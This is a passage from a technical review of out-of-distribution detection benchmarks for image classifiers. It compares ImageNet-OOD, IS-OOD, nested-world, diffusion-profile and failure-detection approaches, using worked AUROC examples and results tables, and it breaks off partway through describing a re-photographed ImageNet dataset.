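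The researchers spent 20 hours looking at 50 random images at a time and picked 1,000 classes that they could distinguish from their known sister classes. They then applied a rule about how broadly to read the known classes, which the next subsection explains. Finally, they spent six hours reviewing the 1,000 images that a network placed closest to ImageNet's validation images, and this check caught the aqualungs. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

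Some overlap may remain. The final list includes "drumhead" and "volleyball net", while "drum" and "volleyball" are known ImageNet classes. Unless the review removed the relevant images, these two classes have the same problem as the aqualung. Unlike NINCO's review, this one did not cover every image.

### Is a cat a new class for a dog-and-vehicle classifier?

Suppose a classifier trained to separate dogs from vehicles is shown a cat. The cat belongs to a new class according to the label set, but the classifier could have learned its task by separating animals from vehicles. If so, the cat is just an unfamiliar kind of animal, and one of the classifier's two outputs is correct for it. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift". They compare it to training data in which one subgroup dominates a class, such as a set of animal photographs that contains only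 dogs.

To see how much depends on the name, take one network trained on ordinary photographs of dogs and of vehicles, including trucks. It has two outputs. The second is called "vehicle", and the first could be called "dog", "canine" or "animal", since each name is true of every training picture. Four test images then get these verdicts:

| Image | "dog" or "vehicle" | "canine" or "vehicle" | "animal" or "vehicle" |
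|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | new class | new class | known class, changed appearance |
| Sketched dog | known class, changed appearance | known class, changed appearance | known class, changed appearance |
| Wolf | new class | known class, changed appearance | known class, changed appearance |
| Blurred truck | known class, changed appearance | known class, changed appearance | known class, changed appearance |

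The verdicts on the sketch and the truck stay the same because their names fit all three lists. The verdicts on the cat and the wolf change, even though every column uses the same network.

The detector's measured quality changes too. Suppose the OOD scores are 0.60 for the cat, 0.50 for the sketched dog, 0.30 for the wolf and 0.20 for the truck. Under "dog", the cat and the wolf should be flagged. The wolf scores below the sketched dog, so only three of the four pairs of unknown and known images are in the right order, and the AUROC is 75%. Under "canine", only the cat is unknown, and it scores higher than the other three images, so the AUROC is 100%. Under "animal", no image is unknown, so the AUROC is undefined and every flag is a false alarm.

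ImageNet-OOD always uses the broadest reading of each known class. It finds the common ancestors of every pair of known classes, then replaces each known class with a broader one just below such an ancestor. The broader class still excludes the other known classes, but nothing it covers can serve as an unknown class. If the known classes were dogs and vehicles, for example, neither cats nor wolves could be unknown classes.

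How far the rule can widen a known class depends on the other known classes. With 1,000 of them, most can't be widened very far. "Microwave" can't become "kitchen appliance", because toasters are also kitchen appliances and have their own class. Food processors therefore count as new and are included in ImageNet-OOD. If microwaves were the only known kitchen appliance, the rule would widen "microwave" to "kitchen appliance" and remove food processors from the test.

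The outcome also depends on how the hierarchy is arranged, even if the photographs and the classifier stay the same. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky widen "dog" to "animal" in their example, which is natural if animals and vehicles are neighbouring branches. If the neighbouring branches were instead "living thing" and "artefact", the same rule would widen the classes to those and exclude oak trees and chairs as well as cats.

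Ahmed and Courville would let the task decide what counts as a new class. If a homeowner installs a door that should open only for the dog, a cat is a new class even if the network has learned "animal", and the network's broad notion of a dog is the mistake a detector should catch. The rule behind ImageNet-OOD removes such cases from the test. This is defensible because the dataset is meant to measure how detectors react to shifts that are clearly semantic rather than covariate, but it makes the results a poor guide to how often a real system will accept a cat as a dog.

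### New classes against ordinary and redrawn images

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on the 1,000 known classes. The goal was to detect new classes, so a detector should flag unknown classes and accept known ones in any style. They first compared ordinary ImageNet photographs with two unknown sets, ImageNet-OOD and OpenImage-O (whose images come from outside ImageNet). They then replaced the ordinary photographs with ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,000 sketches of known classes. The table gives the mean AUROC for seven of the nine scores. Max-Cosine compares the direction of an image's features with that of each class, and ASH-B is a version of the ASH method from the previous section.

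| Score | Ordinary vs OpenImage-O | Ordinary vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-C vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
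| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |

On OpenImage-O, ViM beats MSP by 4.3 points and ASH-B beats it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM and MSP tie at 79.8%, ASH-B is slightly behind, and no method beats MSP by a full point. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky conclude that the newer methods' earlier gains came from covariate shift in the older tests. The images on which the methods disagree most give this some support, because ViM tends to flag pictures that look like textures more than MSP does, and ASH-B tends to flag pictures with text more than MSP does. The researchers also found that OpenImage-O's examples looked less like ImageNet's than ImageNet-OOD's did.

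A second possible explanation is that ImageNet-OOD's classes are closer in meaning to the known classes than OpenImage-O's are. ImageNet-OOD consists of sister classes of the known ones, such as food processors for microwaves, and in OpenOOD's results newer methods also gained little on near data. Moving from OpenImage-O to ImageNet-OOD changes both the source of the images and the nearness of the classes, so it is unclear from the comparison which change removed the gains.

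The fall in the last three columns is easier to interpret, because the unknown images stay the same. When the known images are renditions instead of ordinary photographs, MSP drops from 79.8% to 48.0% and ViM from 79.8% to 35.9%, so ViM usually scores a painting or toy version of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of an unknown one. The two lower figures are very close to the 47% and 35% calculated in the previous section for the shifted images in OpenOOD's test, where the unknown images were SSB-hard and NINCO. Contamination in SSB-hard is therefore unlikely to be the main reason detectors do so badly on the full spectrum.

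Renditions might score as more unusual only because they differ more from ImageNet's photographs than the new classes do. To check this, the ImageNet-OOD paper used a network trained without labels on a different image collection to measure each image's distance from its closest ImageNet photograph. It divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance, then fitted a straight line to AUROC against distance for each set. At similar distances, the newer scores still detected renditions more easily than new classes. For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval of the line's intercept was 0.850 to 0.874 for renditions and 0.755 to 0.779 for new classes. The intervals also did not overlap for ViM or for ReAct, a score that caps unusually large activations, but they overlapped for MSP.

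The result depends on how that network measures distance, and a benchmark in the next section that grades both shifts gives the opposite result about which one detectors are more sensitive to. In one example of the effect, a classifier correctly named an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and all the scores ranked the photograph as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the classifier was still 98% confident in the right answer, but the scores ranked the photograph lower. MSP ranked it as more familiar than 95.3% of the unknown images, the energy score 83.7%, and ViM only 61.6%.

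ViM and the other newer scores do no better when the goal is failure detection, which a later section describes.

### Detectors on networks that have learned nothing

The researchers also ran seven of the scores on five networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so every class is new to them. A score that responds only to the novelty of a class should therefore have an AUROC of about 50% on any test set.

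For ImageNet-OOD, it did. On heavily blurred images from ImageNet-C, the AUROC was above 50%, so blurred images tended to be scored as unusual. It was below 50% on images with heavy noise, and usually on ImageNet-R too. The pattern was similar for two other network designs, except for ViM on one of them.

This is a useful control for the test sets. A random network still responds to edges and contrast, so an AUROC far from 50% means that the two sets of images differ in ways unrelated to any learned class. These scores detect no such difference for ImageNet-OOD. The pixel model that Ahmed and Courville used to test CIFAR-10 and the first-layer detector on the digit benchmark served the same purpose.

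The result on random networks is weaker evidence about detectors in use. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky take it to mean that the scores are biased towards certain covariate shifts even before training. But scores from random networks tend to accept the renditions in ImageNet-R as in-distribution, while scores from trained networks flag them more readily than new classes. The cause of the bias in random networks therefore can't explain why trained networks flag renditions.

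### Clean tests and models that know many words

Researchers have since used both test sets for models that compare images with words. Adaloglou and colleagues chose six unknown sets for low overlap with ImageNet and tested a large version of CLIP on them. Their baselines include MCM and two versions of NegLabel, with 10,000 and 40,000 words to reject. Their own method, ClusterMine, never sees the official label set. It sorts the training photographs into clusters, lets the photographs in each cluster vote for the best-matching word in WordNet, and treats the winning words as the known classes. All other words in the list become words to reject. The AUROC on three of the six sets was:

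| Method | iNaturalist | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 96.62% | 88.78% | 89.65% |
| NegLabel, 10,000 words | 99.40% | 88.70% | 82.72% |
| NegLabel, 40,000 words | 98.64% | 90.26% | 88.40% |
| ClusterMine | 99.00% | 92.87% | 91.53% |

NegLabel with 10,000 words looks like a clear improvement on iNaturalist's plants, but it makes no difference on NINCO and is seven points worse than MCM on ImageNet-OOD. The method selects words unlike the known class names, which probably caused the same problem on ImageNet-X.

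ClusterMine could help with the dog-and-vehicle problem, because it replaces the official class names with the words that best fit the training photographs. If the photographs show only dogs, the best word would probably be "dog" rather than "animal", and a cat would count as new. Its 91.53% on ImageNet-OOD calls for some caution, because ImageNet took its class names from WordNet, so the words it uses to reject images probably include the names of most of the unknown classes. Adaloglou and colleagues say of an earlier method that knowing those names greatly simplifies the task. NegLabel's gain of almost six points from a longer word list is consistent with this. Even with this probable advantage, ClusterMine accepts 38% of the images in ImageNet-OOD at the usual threshold.

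### The price of a clean test

Every step in building ImageNet-OOD removed kinds of images that a deployed model will meet. For example, people will show an instrument classifier a viola, and a musician would want it not to label the viola a violin. Leaving violas out is reasonable, because an annotator who can't tell the two apart can't label them reliably. But the images that are hardest for annotators are probably among the hardest for models too. The last check had a similar effect, because the researchers searched for doubtful cases among the images closest to known ones, which is also where near out-of-distribution images are found. Contamination makes detectors look worse than they are, while this kind of cleaning is likely to make them look better.

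The largest loss in ImageNet-OOD is living things. It contains people, fruit and vegetables but no animals in the ordinary sense, so it provides almost no test of whether a detector can recognize a new species. Ahmed and Courville gave this as one of their main examples of why detectors are useful, and ImageNet's annotators made a real error of this kind when they labelled a freshwater fish "electric ray".

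Removing animals from ImageNet-OOD but not from the known classes also creates a new shortcut. About 400 of the 1,000 known classes are animals. A detector could accept any image with an animal in it and give all other images the same score. It would rank the 40% of known images that show animals correctly and do no better than chance on the rest, so its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, without any ability to detect new classes. MSP scores 79.8%. Real detectors don't work like this, but networks are often more confident about some kinds of object than others, and this could account for part of any score on ImageNet-OOD. The test on untrained networks would not reveal the problem, because a random network doesn't recognise animals. Comparing ImageNet-OOD only with the known classes that aren't animals would remove the shortcut without requiring new images.

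## Measuring the two shifts by degree instead of drawing a line

ImageNet-OOD includes only classes judged to be clearly new. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Xingming Long and three co-authors, keeps the doubtful images and measures how far each one is from the known data in meaning and, separately, in appearance. On its benchmark, IS-OOD, most detectors respond mainly to differences in meaning, which seems to contradict the ImageNet-OOD result that newer detectors respond more to differences in appearance.

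### The heap of sand

The argument for measuring degrees comes from the sorites paradox. If you take one grain from a heap of sand, you still have a heap, but if you keep going you eventually have no heap, and no single grain seems to make the difference. Long et al. think there is likewise no precise point at which an image becomes different enough to count as OOD, so they would rather measure how different it is.

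Their main example is "African elephant", a known ImageNet class. A benchmark that compares only names would treat "African bush elephant" as a new class. They also mention corn labeled "food" and an "athlete" wearing a T-shirt, which is a known class.

The heap puzzle doesn't fit these examples very well, because a careful annotator could settle all three. An African bush elephant is an African elephant, corn is a food, and the T-shirt is visible in the picture. NINCO and ImageNet-OOD are meant to remove this kind of contamination. The puzzle better fits cases where experts would hesitate too, such as crosses between dogs and wolves.

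Even when the shifts are measured by degree, a detector needs a cutoff to decide whether to accept or flag each image. IS-OOD also keeps a binary division when it computes AUROC, counting every test image as OOD however small the shift.

### Splitting CLIP's features in two

The measure starts with f, the list of numbers CLIP uses to represent an image. Multiplying f by a square matrix W gives a new list of the same length. The first half, f_sem, is meant to hold the image's meaning, and the second half, f_cov, everything else. W is orthogonal, so it only rotates or reflects f and loses no information.

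The researchers learn W from text, because it is easy to change one part of a sentence and leave the rest alone. Each training step uses three texts, for example:

- T: "a photo of a dog"
- T′: "a painting of a dog" (new style)
- T″: "a photo of a fox" (new object)

In the semantic half, T should be closer to T′ than to T″, so training lowers the loss

L_sem = d(T_sem, T′_sem) − d(T_sem, T″_sem) + α

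where α is a fixed margin and d is the cosine distance, or one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A second loss does the reverse for the covariate half. CLIP places pictures near matching texts, so the researchers then apply the same W to images. They call the method Language Aligned Image feature Decomposition (LAID).

Each test image x gets two numbers, its smallest distances to the known images z:

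D_sem(x) = min_z d(x_sem, z_sem)

D_cov(x) = min_z d(x_cov, z_cov)

Suppose each half has only two numbers and there are two known images. One is a photograph of a dog, with semantic half (1, 0) and covariate half (1, 0). The other is a drawing of a truck, with (0, 1) in both halves. Three test images then get these distances:

| Test image | Semantic half | Covariate half | D_sem | D_cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
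| Photograph of a fox | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Watercolour of a fox | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Drawing of a dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The watercolour's semantic distance is measured to the dog and its covariate distance to the truck. Because the two minimums can come from different images, the drawn dog has no shift of either kind, even though the known data contain no drawn dogs.

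In practice, the researchers use the tenth-nearest known image instead of the nearest, which makes the measure less noisy. They divide each axis into eight levels and sort 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K into the resulting 64 subsets, with ImageNet-1K as the known data.

To check the split, they classified ImageNet photographs using each half of the features on its own. Accuracy was 67.5% with the semantic half and 7.3% with the covariate half, compared with 70.1% with the full features. They conclude that the covariate half contains very little about meaning. But guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the covariate half clearly contains some information about the class.

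The subsets are also very uneven. Of the images with the smallest covariate shift, 45% also have the smallest semantic shift, and of those with the largest covariate shift, 88% also have the largest semantic shift. The researchers attribute this to ImageNet-21K, where unusual objects tend to come in unusual styles. The leak could also be part of the cause, because it would make a new class raise both distances.

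### Results on real and generated images

The researchers tested eight detectors on a standard network, each time comparing one subset with ordinary ImageNet test images. For six of them, AUROC was nearly 40 points higher at the largest semantic shift than at the smallest. AUROC changed much less for the other two, GradNorm and RankFeat.

Their sensitivity measure is the absolute value of the slope of a straight line fitted to AUROC across the eight levels. MSP has a semantic sensitivity of 5.59 points per level, or about 39 points from the first level to the last. The table keeps the slope's sign, so a negative value means AUROC falls as the shift grows. Its last two columns are for generated images. KNN scores an image by its distance to nearby training images in the network's feature space.

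| Score | Semantic, real | Covariate, real | Semantic, generated | Covariate, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| KNN | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +2.71 | +0.72 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |

On real images, a larger covariate shift makes unknown objects slightly harder to detect, perhaps because the network can no longer make out what they are. The researchers call this effect small, but for MSP it totals almost 14 points from the first level to the last. The true effect may be larger, because the researchers leave out subsets with too few images. The averages at high covariate levels therefore come mostly from images with a large semantic shift, which are easier to detect.

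Part of the rise in AUROC with semantic shift may be due to contamination. ImageNet-1K is part of ImageNet-21K, and *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes no step that removes the known classes from the test images. The lowest semantic levels therefore probably contain many ordinary pictures of known objects, which a good detector accepts. If MSP detected every truly new class with an AUROC of 80% and scored known objects like any other ImageNet photograph, AUROC would be 50% in a subset of only known objects and 80% in a subset without any. That difference would explain 30 of the nearly 40 points. Some of the rise is probably real, though, because *ImageNet-OOD* also found that detection improves with distance, and it used cleaned classes and measured distance with a different network.

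ImageNet-21K has few drastic changes of style, so the researchers also generated 320,000 images with a text-to-image model. This dataset, Syn-IS, combines ImageNet-21K labels with 51 styles, including stained glass, film noir and papercut. On these images, a larger covariate shift made detection easier for five of the eight scores, compared with only one on real images. For the Mahalanobis score, the covariate slope was steeper than the semantic one. The researchers suggest that a mild change of style hides the object, while an extreme one looks unusual in itself.

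Semantic sensitivity was lower on Syn-IS's generated images than on real images for most scores, because even the images closest in meaning were fairly easy to detect. Generated images have patterns of their own that a detector can pick up. GradNorm's semantic sensitivity more than doubled, so its weak response to meaning on real images may not be a general property of the method. The levels of the two datasets aren't strictly comparable, since the researchers sorted Syn-IS by the text of each prompt, not by the finished image.

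### Do detectors respond more to meaning or to appearance?

In IS-OOD, images with a changed appearance are among those a detector should flag, but in ImageNet-OOD's main comparison, they show known classes and are among those it should accept.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and ordinary photographs of known classes have a mean of 0. A new class adds 1.2 to the score, and so does an unfamiliar style. The AUROC is then Φ(difference in means / √2):

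| Images to accept | Images to flag | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, known classes | Photographs, new classes | 80% |
| Photographs, known classes | Drawings, new classes | 96% |
| Drawings, known classes | Photographs, new classes | 50% |
| Photographs, known classes | Drawings, known classes | 80% |

This detector responds equally to class and style. Including the drawings among the images to flag raises its AUROC by about 15 points, while including them among the images to accept lowers it by about 30. MSP's drop from 79.8% to between 46.4% and 55.5% on ImageNet-OOD is therefore compatible with a much smaller covariate effect in IS-OOD.

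But this can't be the whole explanation. Under the model, AUROC should rise with covariate shift in IS-OOD, but on real images it falls. ImageNet-OOD's comparison at matched distances also treats the ImageNet-R renditions as images to flag, as in the last row of the table, and three newer scores still detected them more easily than new classes.

Three other differences probably matter. First, the covariate shifts in ImageNet-21K are mild compared with the paintings and toys in ImageNet-R, and the results on Syn-IS suggest that stronger shifts have a different effect. Second, most of the restyled images in IS-OOD also show unknown objects, about which the classifier is already unsure, so a change of style can't lower its confidence as much. Third, the units differ. A sensitivity of 5.59 per semantic level can't be compared directly with one of 1.95 per covariate level, because the researchers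 chose the width of the levels separately for each axis. Doubling the width of the covariate levels would roughly double the second number.

A later paper from the same team has a more direct comparison. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, tested detectors on new classes and on changed images of known ones, always against ordinary ImageNet photographs:

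| Score | SSB-hard (new) | NINCO (new) | ImageNet-C (known) | ImageNet-R (known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.1% | 80.2% | 78.6% | 80.7% |
| Energy | 72.4% | 79.5% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| KNN | 63.8% | 80.0% | 85.9% | 88.5% |

KNN had the highest semantic sensitivity of all the scores on IS-OOD, yet it flags damaged and redrawn known objects more readily than new classes. IS-OOD's results therefore show only that differences in meaning have more influence on detection within ImageNet-21K, where styles vary little, and not that detectors ignore style.

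### The same dogs under two lists of labels

LAID compares images with images and, like the frequency-based definitions of Viviers and colleagues, doesn't use the label set, so its result is the same whether a classifier has a separate class for each dog breed or a single "dog" class.

Long and colleagues trained one network to tell 100 dog breeds apart. They trained another with the same breeds merged into a single class, plus 99 classes of other things. They then tested whether each network could separate 26 unseen breeds from the 100 familiar ones. MSP's AUROC was 74.0% with separate breeds and 51.4% with one dog class. Both networks were tested on the same images, so LAID would give the unseen breeds about the same semantic shift.

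The measure also relies on how CLIP represents meaning. The researchers call CLIP a "referee" and assume that its training covered everything in the benchmark. This is reasonable for the ordinary classifiers they tested, but detectors built on CLIP could gain an advantage, because the same features would be used both to measure how unusual an image is and to detect it. The training sentences limit covariate shift to style, lighting and image processing, so a new background counts as a semantic shift. For an object classifier, a bed in a kitchen would therefore be a semantic shift, although Ahmed and Courville wanted the classifier to ignore that change.

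In the later paper, Long and colleagues make the definition depend on the classes. If μ_1, ..., μ_k are the average features of the k known classes, the "semantic difference space" is

S = span{μ_1 − μ_2, ..., μ_{k−1} − μ_k}

which contains every direction in which the class averages differ. All directions at right angles to S are covariate. If dogs have their average at (1, 0) and cats at (−1, 0), S is the horizontal axis. The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions, a trained linear classifier ignores everything outside S. Foxes with their average at (1, 5) would then get the same outputs as dogs, however far away they are. In a test with artificial data, three detectors scored between 49% and 52% when the new class differed only outside S, and between 73% and 80% when it also differed inside.

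The researchers also trained networks on the same DomainNet images either to name 300 objects or to name five styles. MSP's AUROC on new objects and new styles was:

| Network trained to name | New objects | Quick drawings | Infographics | Clipart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 73–76% | 80.4% | 76.2% | 53.0% |
| Styles | 51–52% | 94.8% | 82.4% | 84.5% |

The style networks barely detect new objects, as the theory predicts. But the object networks detect two of the three new styles at least as well as they detect new objects, so the theory holds in only one direction. The exception is clipart, the style in which the network still classifies most objects correctly (61.7%, compared with 14.5% for quick drawings).

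Long and colleagues recommend testing detectors mainly on shifts inside S, because a model can't be expected to detect the others. This is sensible for an unseen breed when the classifier has a single dog class, since "dog" is still the right answer. But the foxes at (1, 5) belong to a new class under any list that lacks foxes, and the classifier would confidently label them as dogs. Leaving such cases out of a benchmark would hide the errors that are most important for a detector to catch.

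### Nested categories

Another alternative to a single line is to draw several. Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *SeNeDiF-OOD*, sort inputs into nested "worlds" around the task. For a classifier of dog breeds, from the outside in, these are:

- **Far world:** medical scans, textures and handwritten characters.
- **Near world:** ordinary photographs of people, vehicles or buildings.
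- **Superclasses:** animals, then mammals, then canines.
- **Full problem world:** all dogs, including unfamiliar breeds.
- **Known world:** the breeds in the training data.

An image passes through a series of gates, each with its own detector or classifier, and the gate that stops it indicates why it was rejected. A fox would get as far as the canine gate, and an unseen breed of dog would reach the last gate, where developers could collect the image for retraining. Unlike LAID, this scheme depends on the label set, because if the classifier had a single dog class, no breed would count as unknown.

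The team tested it on MonuMAI, an app that recognises four architectural styles in photographs of monuments. The test set had 6,354 images, of which 1,038 showed monuments in known styles. The four gates had AUROCs between 95.0% and 97.7% on their separate tasks. Together, they accepted 76% of the known monuments, and 88% of the images they accepted were correct. The app's existing filter accepted 90% of the known monuments, but only 41% of the images it accepted were correct. That filter is a weak baseline because it rejects an image only when it finds no architectural elements, so the comparison doesn't show whether four gates are better than one good detector.

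Errors also accumulate from gate to gate. The four gates let through 97.8%, 98.0%, 94.2% and 81.2% of the images they should accept. If their errors were independent, about 73% of known monuments would pass all four, close to the measured 76%. Most of the loss occurs at the last gate, which separates known from unknown styles.

The worlds form a single scale that does not treat covariate shift separately. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues define the app's near world as colour photographs of real scenes. A pencil drawing of a Gothic cathedral would therefore belong to the far world, along with the handwritten digits, even though Gothic is one of the four known styles.

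### Profiles instead of a single score

The type of shift matters because it determines what to do next. An operator might clean up a noisy image, throw away an irrelevant one and keep a new class for retraining. But if a blurred dog and a fox both get an OOD score of 0.60, the operator can't tell from the score which is which. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that unless a score almost completely determines the input, different distributions of inputs can produce exactly the same distribution of scores.

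DISC gives each image a profile of many numbers. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images like those in its training data. DISC adds noise to an image at several strengths, uses the model to remove it, and compares the noisy and cleaned versions on measures including pixel error, local structure, texture and similarity computed by another network. With M measures at each of N noise levels, the profile has M × N numbers.

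To test the profiles, the team trained a small network to name the type of shift from labelled examples. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the types were adversarial changes, mirror images, blacked-out pixels, butterflies and MNIST digits. With ImageNet, they were CIFAR-10, MNIST and three ImageNet variants, one of them ImageNet-C. The accuracy was:

| Input to the network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
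| MSP alone | 37.6% | 20.2% |
| Energy score alone | 43.1% | 23.5% |
| All the standard scores together | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| DISC profile | 71.3% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, combining the standard scores works about as well as the diffusion profile, so most of the benefit there comes from using more than one number. On ImageNet, the profile is clearly better. It takes more computation than an ordinary score because the diffusion model processes each image at several noise levels.

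Each "type" in these tests is one dataset or one kind of damage, and the network was trained on examples of all of them. The network could recognise MNIST by its black backgrounds without learning anything general about new classes. Jaziri and colleagues do not test whether a profile can identify an unfamiliar kind of damage as covariate shift, or an unfamiliar animal as semantic shift.

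## Counting an image as in-distribution only if the model gets it right

The measures and profiles in the previous section describe how an image differs from the training data, but people who rely on a classifier usually care more about whether its answer is wrong. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) therefore define the images to accept as those a given model classifies correctly, and the images to flag as all the others. This definition treats all errors the same, whether they come from a new class, a changed appearance or an ordinary mistake.

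If f(x) is the model's answer for image x and y is the true class, the correct decision z is

- z = +1 (accept) if f(x) = y
- z = −1 (flag) if f(x) ≠ y

An image from a new class always gets −1, because its correct class isn't in the model's label set. Flagging the images labeled −1 is called failure detection. The older goal, new-class detection, is to flag every image whose class is outside the label set and no others.

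### One blurred dog and two models

Suppose two classifiers of dogs and cats receive the same blurred photograph of a dog. Model A, trained only on sharp photographs, classifies it as a cat, while Model B, which also trained on blurred copies, classifies it as a dog. The table compares the new definition with two older rules. The full-spectrum rule accepts any image of a known class. The rule of Hsu and colleagues flags not only unknown classes but also known classes in an unfamiliar style.

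| Image | Full-spectrum | Hsu and colleagues | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog that both models name correctly | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Sharp dog that A calls a cat | accept | accept | flag | accept |
| Blurred dog that A calls a cat | accept | flag | flag | accept |
| Fox | flag | flag | flag | flag |

Averly and Chao treat both older rules as special cases of theirs. The full-spectrum rule would be right for a classifier that never misclassifies a known object. Hsu and colleagues' rule would be right for one that classifies every ordinary photograph correctly and every changed one incorrectly.

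### Results for six classifiers

They tested six ImageNet classifiers with five scores, on four sets of changed images and eight sets of new classes. The next table compares a standard network, ResNet-50, with a version of CLIP that received only the class names. "Accepted" is the share of images that MSP accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Earlier researchers chose the photographs in ImageNet-A because a ResNet-50 got them wrong with high confidence, which explains the zero.

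| Changed images | ResNet-50: correct | ResNet-50: accepted | CLIP: correct | CLIP: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

If a detector should flag every rendition in ImageNet-R, CLIP looks worse than ResNet-50, because maximum softmax probability (MSP) accepts 92.3% of the renditions when used with CLIP. But CLIP also classifies far more of them correctly. If a detector should instead accept every rendition, then accepting the 64% that ResNet-50 misclassifies counts as correct.

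MSP was the best of the five scores at separating right answers from wrong ones on ordinary photographs with every classifier, and generally the best on changed images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the photographs ResNet-50 classifies correctly, MSP also accepts 61.7% of the misclassified ones, compared with 74.9% for the energy score and 78.7% for ViM. No score was consistently best at flagging new classes.

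The new definition also changes the usual threshold, which now has to accept 95% of the correctly classified photographs instead of 95% of all photographs from known classes. Misclassified photographs tend to get low confidence scores, so leaving them out allows a stricter threshold. For MSP on ResNet-50, this alone cuts the share of iNaturalist's plants that the detector wrongly accepts from 52.8% to 29.6%. The detector is no better, so FPR95 figures under the two definitions are not comparable.

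Averly and Chao also report that detectors pick out correct answers on changed images more successfully when the classifier is more accurate on those images. Part of this trend comes from their measure, the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted images that are correct) with recall (the share of correct images that are accepted). If the classifier's accuracy is a, a detector that accepts everything has a precision of a and a recall of 1, so

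F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

On ImageNet-R, this gives 53% for ResNet-50 and 75% for CLIP without any detection. MSP raised these to 69.8% and 80.3%, adding about 17 points for the weaker classifier but only about 5 for the stronger one.

### Measuring the errors that get through

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) had already criticised the field for testing whether a detector recognises images from another dataset, when the stated aim of most papers on OOD detection is to prevent wrong answers. People can disagree about whether an ape of an unfamiliar breed is an outlier for a classifier of apes and bears, but it is easy to check whether the classifier calls it a bear.

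Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, uses six image collections and measures the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. Images are accepted one at a time, from most to least confident, and the AURC is the average over all steps of the error rate among the accepted images. Suppose the classifier gets three of four images right, and the wrong one ranks third. The error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 14.6%. If the wrong one ranked last, the average would be 6.3%.

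AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the ranking. Jaeger and colleagues chose it because some detection methods change the classifier, and therefore which images count as failures. A method that made the classifier worse could add errors that are easy to spot and so raise its own AUROC. Their example is ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet has a higher AUROC for spotting errors than a method that averages the softmax over 50 randomly thinned copies of the network. But the averaging method's classifier makes fewer errors, and its AURC on CIFAR-100 is better, at 6.7% compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet.

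The table shows some results for a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, with CIFAR-100 as the known data. In the second row, the classifier predicts broad groups and is tested on members of those groups that were missing from its training data.

| Test images | MSP | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen members of known groups | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
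| Damaged | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes (CIFAR-10) | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| New classes (house numbers) | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

The largest logit and the Mahalanobis score do slightly better on the CIFAR-10 images, but MSP does better on all three tests with known classes. No published method beat the softmax baseline across the benchmark's full range of shifts.

Rounding may have put MSP at a disadvantage in earlier comparisons. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, a computer rounds many of the highest probabilities to exactly 1 and loses their order. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the transformer's AUROC for spotting its own errors on CIFAR-10 from 85.9% to 94.9%.

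### Photographing ImageNet again under different light

Digital damage, like that in ImageNet-C, only imitates what happens in a camera. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, changed the real light and camera settings instead. They displayed 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes on a large screen in a completely dark room, and photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on or off. They varied three settings:

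- **ISO**, the sensor's sensitivity to light. High values brighten the picture but can add noise.
- **Shutter speed**, which sets how long light reaches the sensor. Long exposures are brighter and can blur movement.
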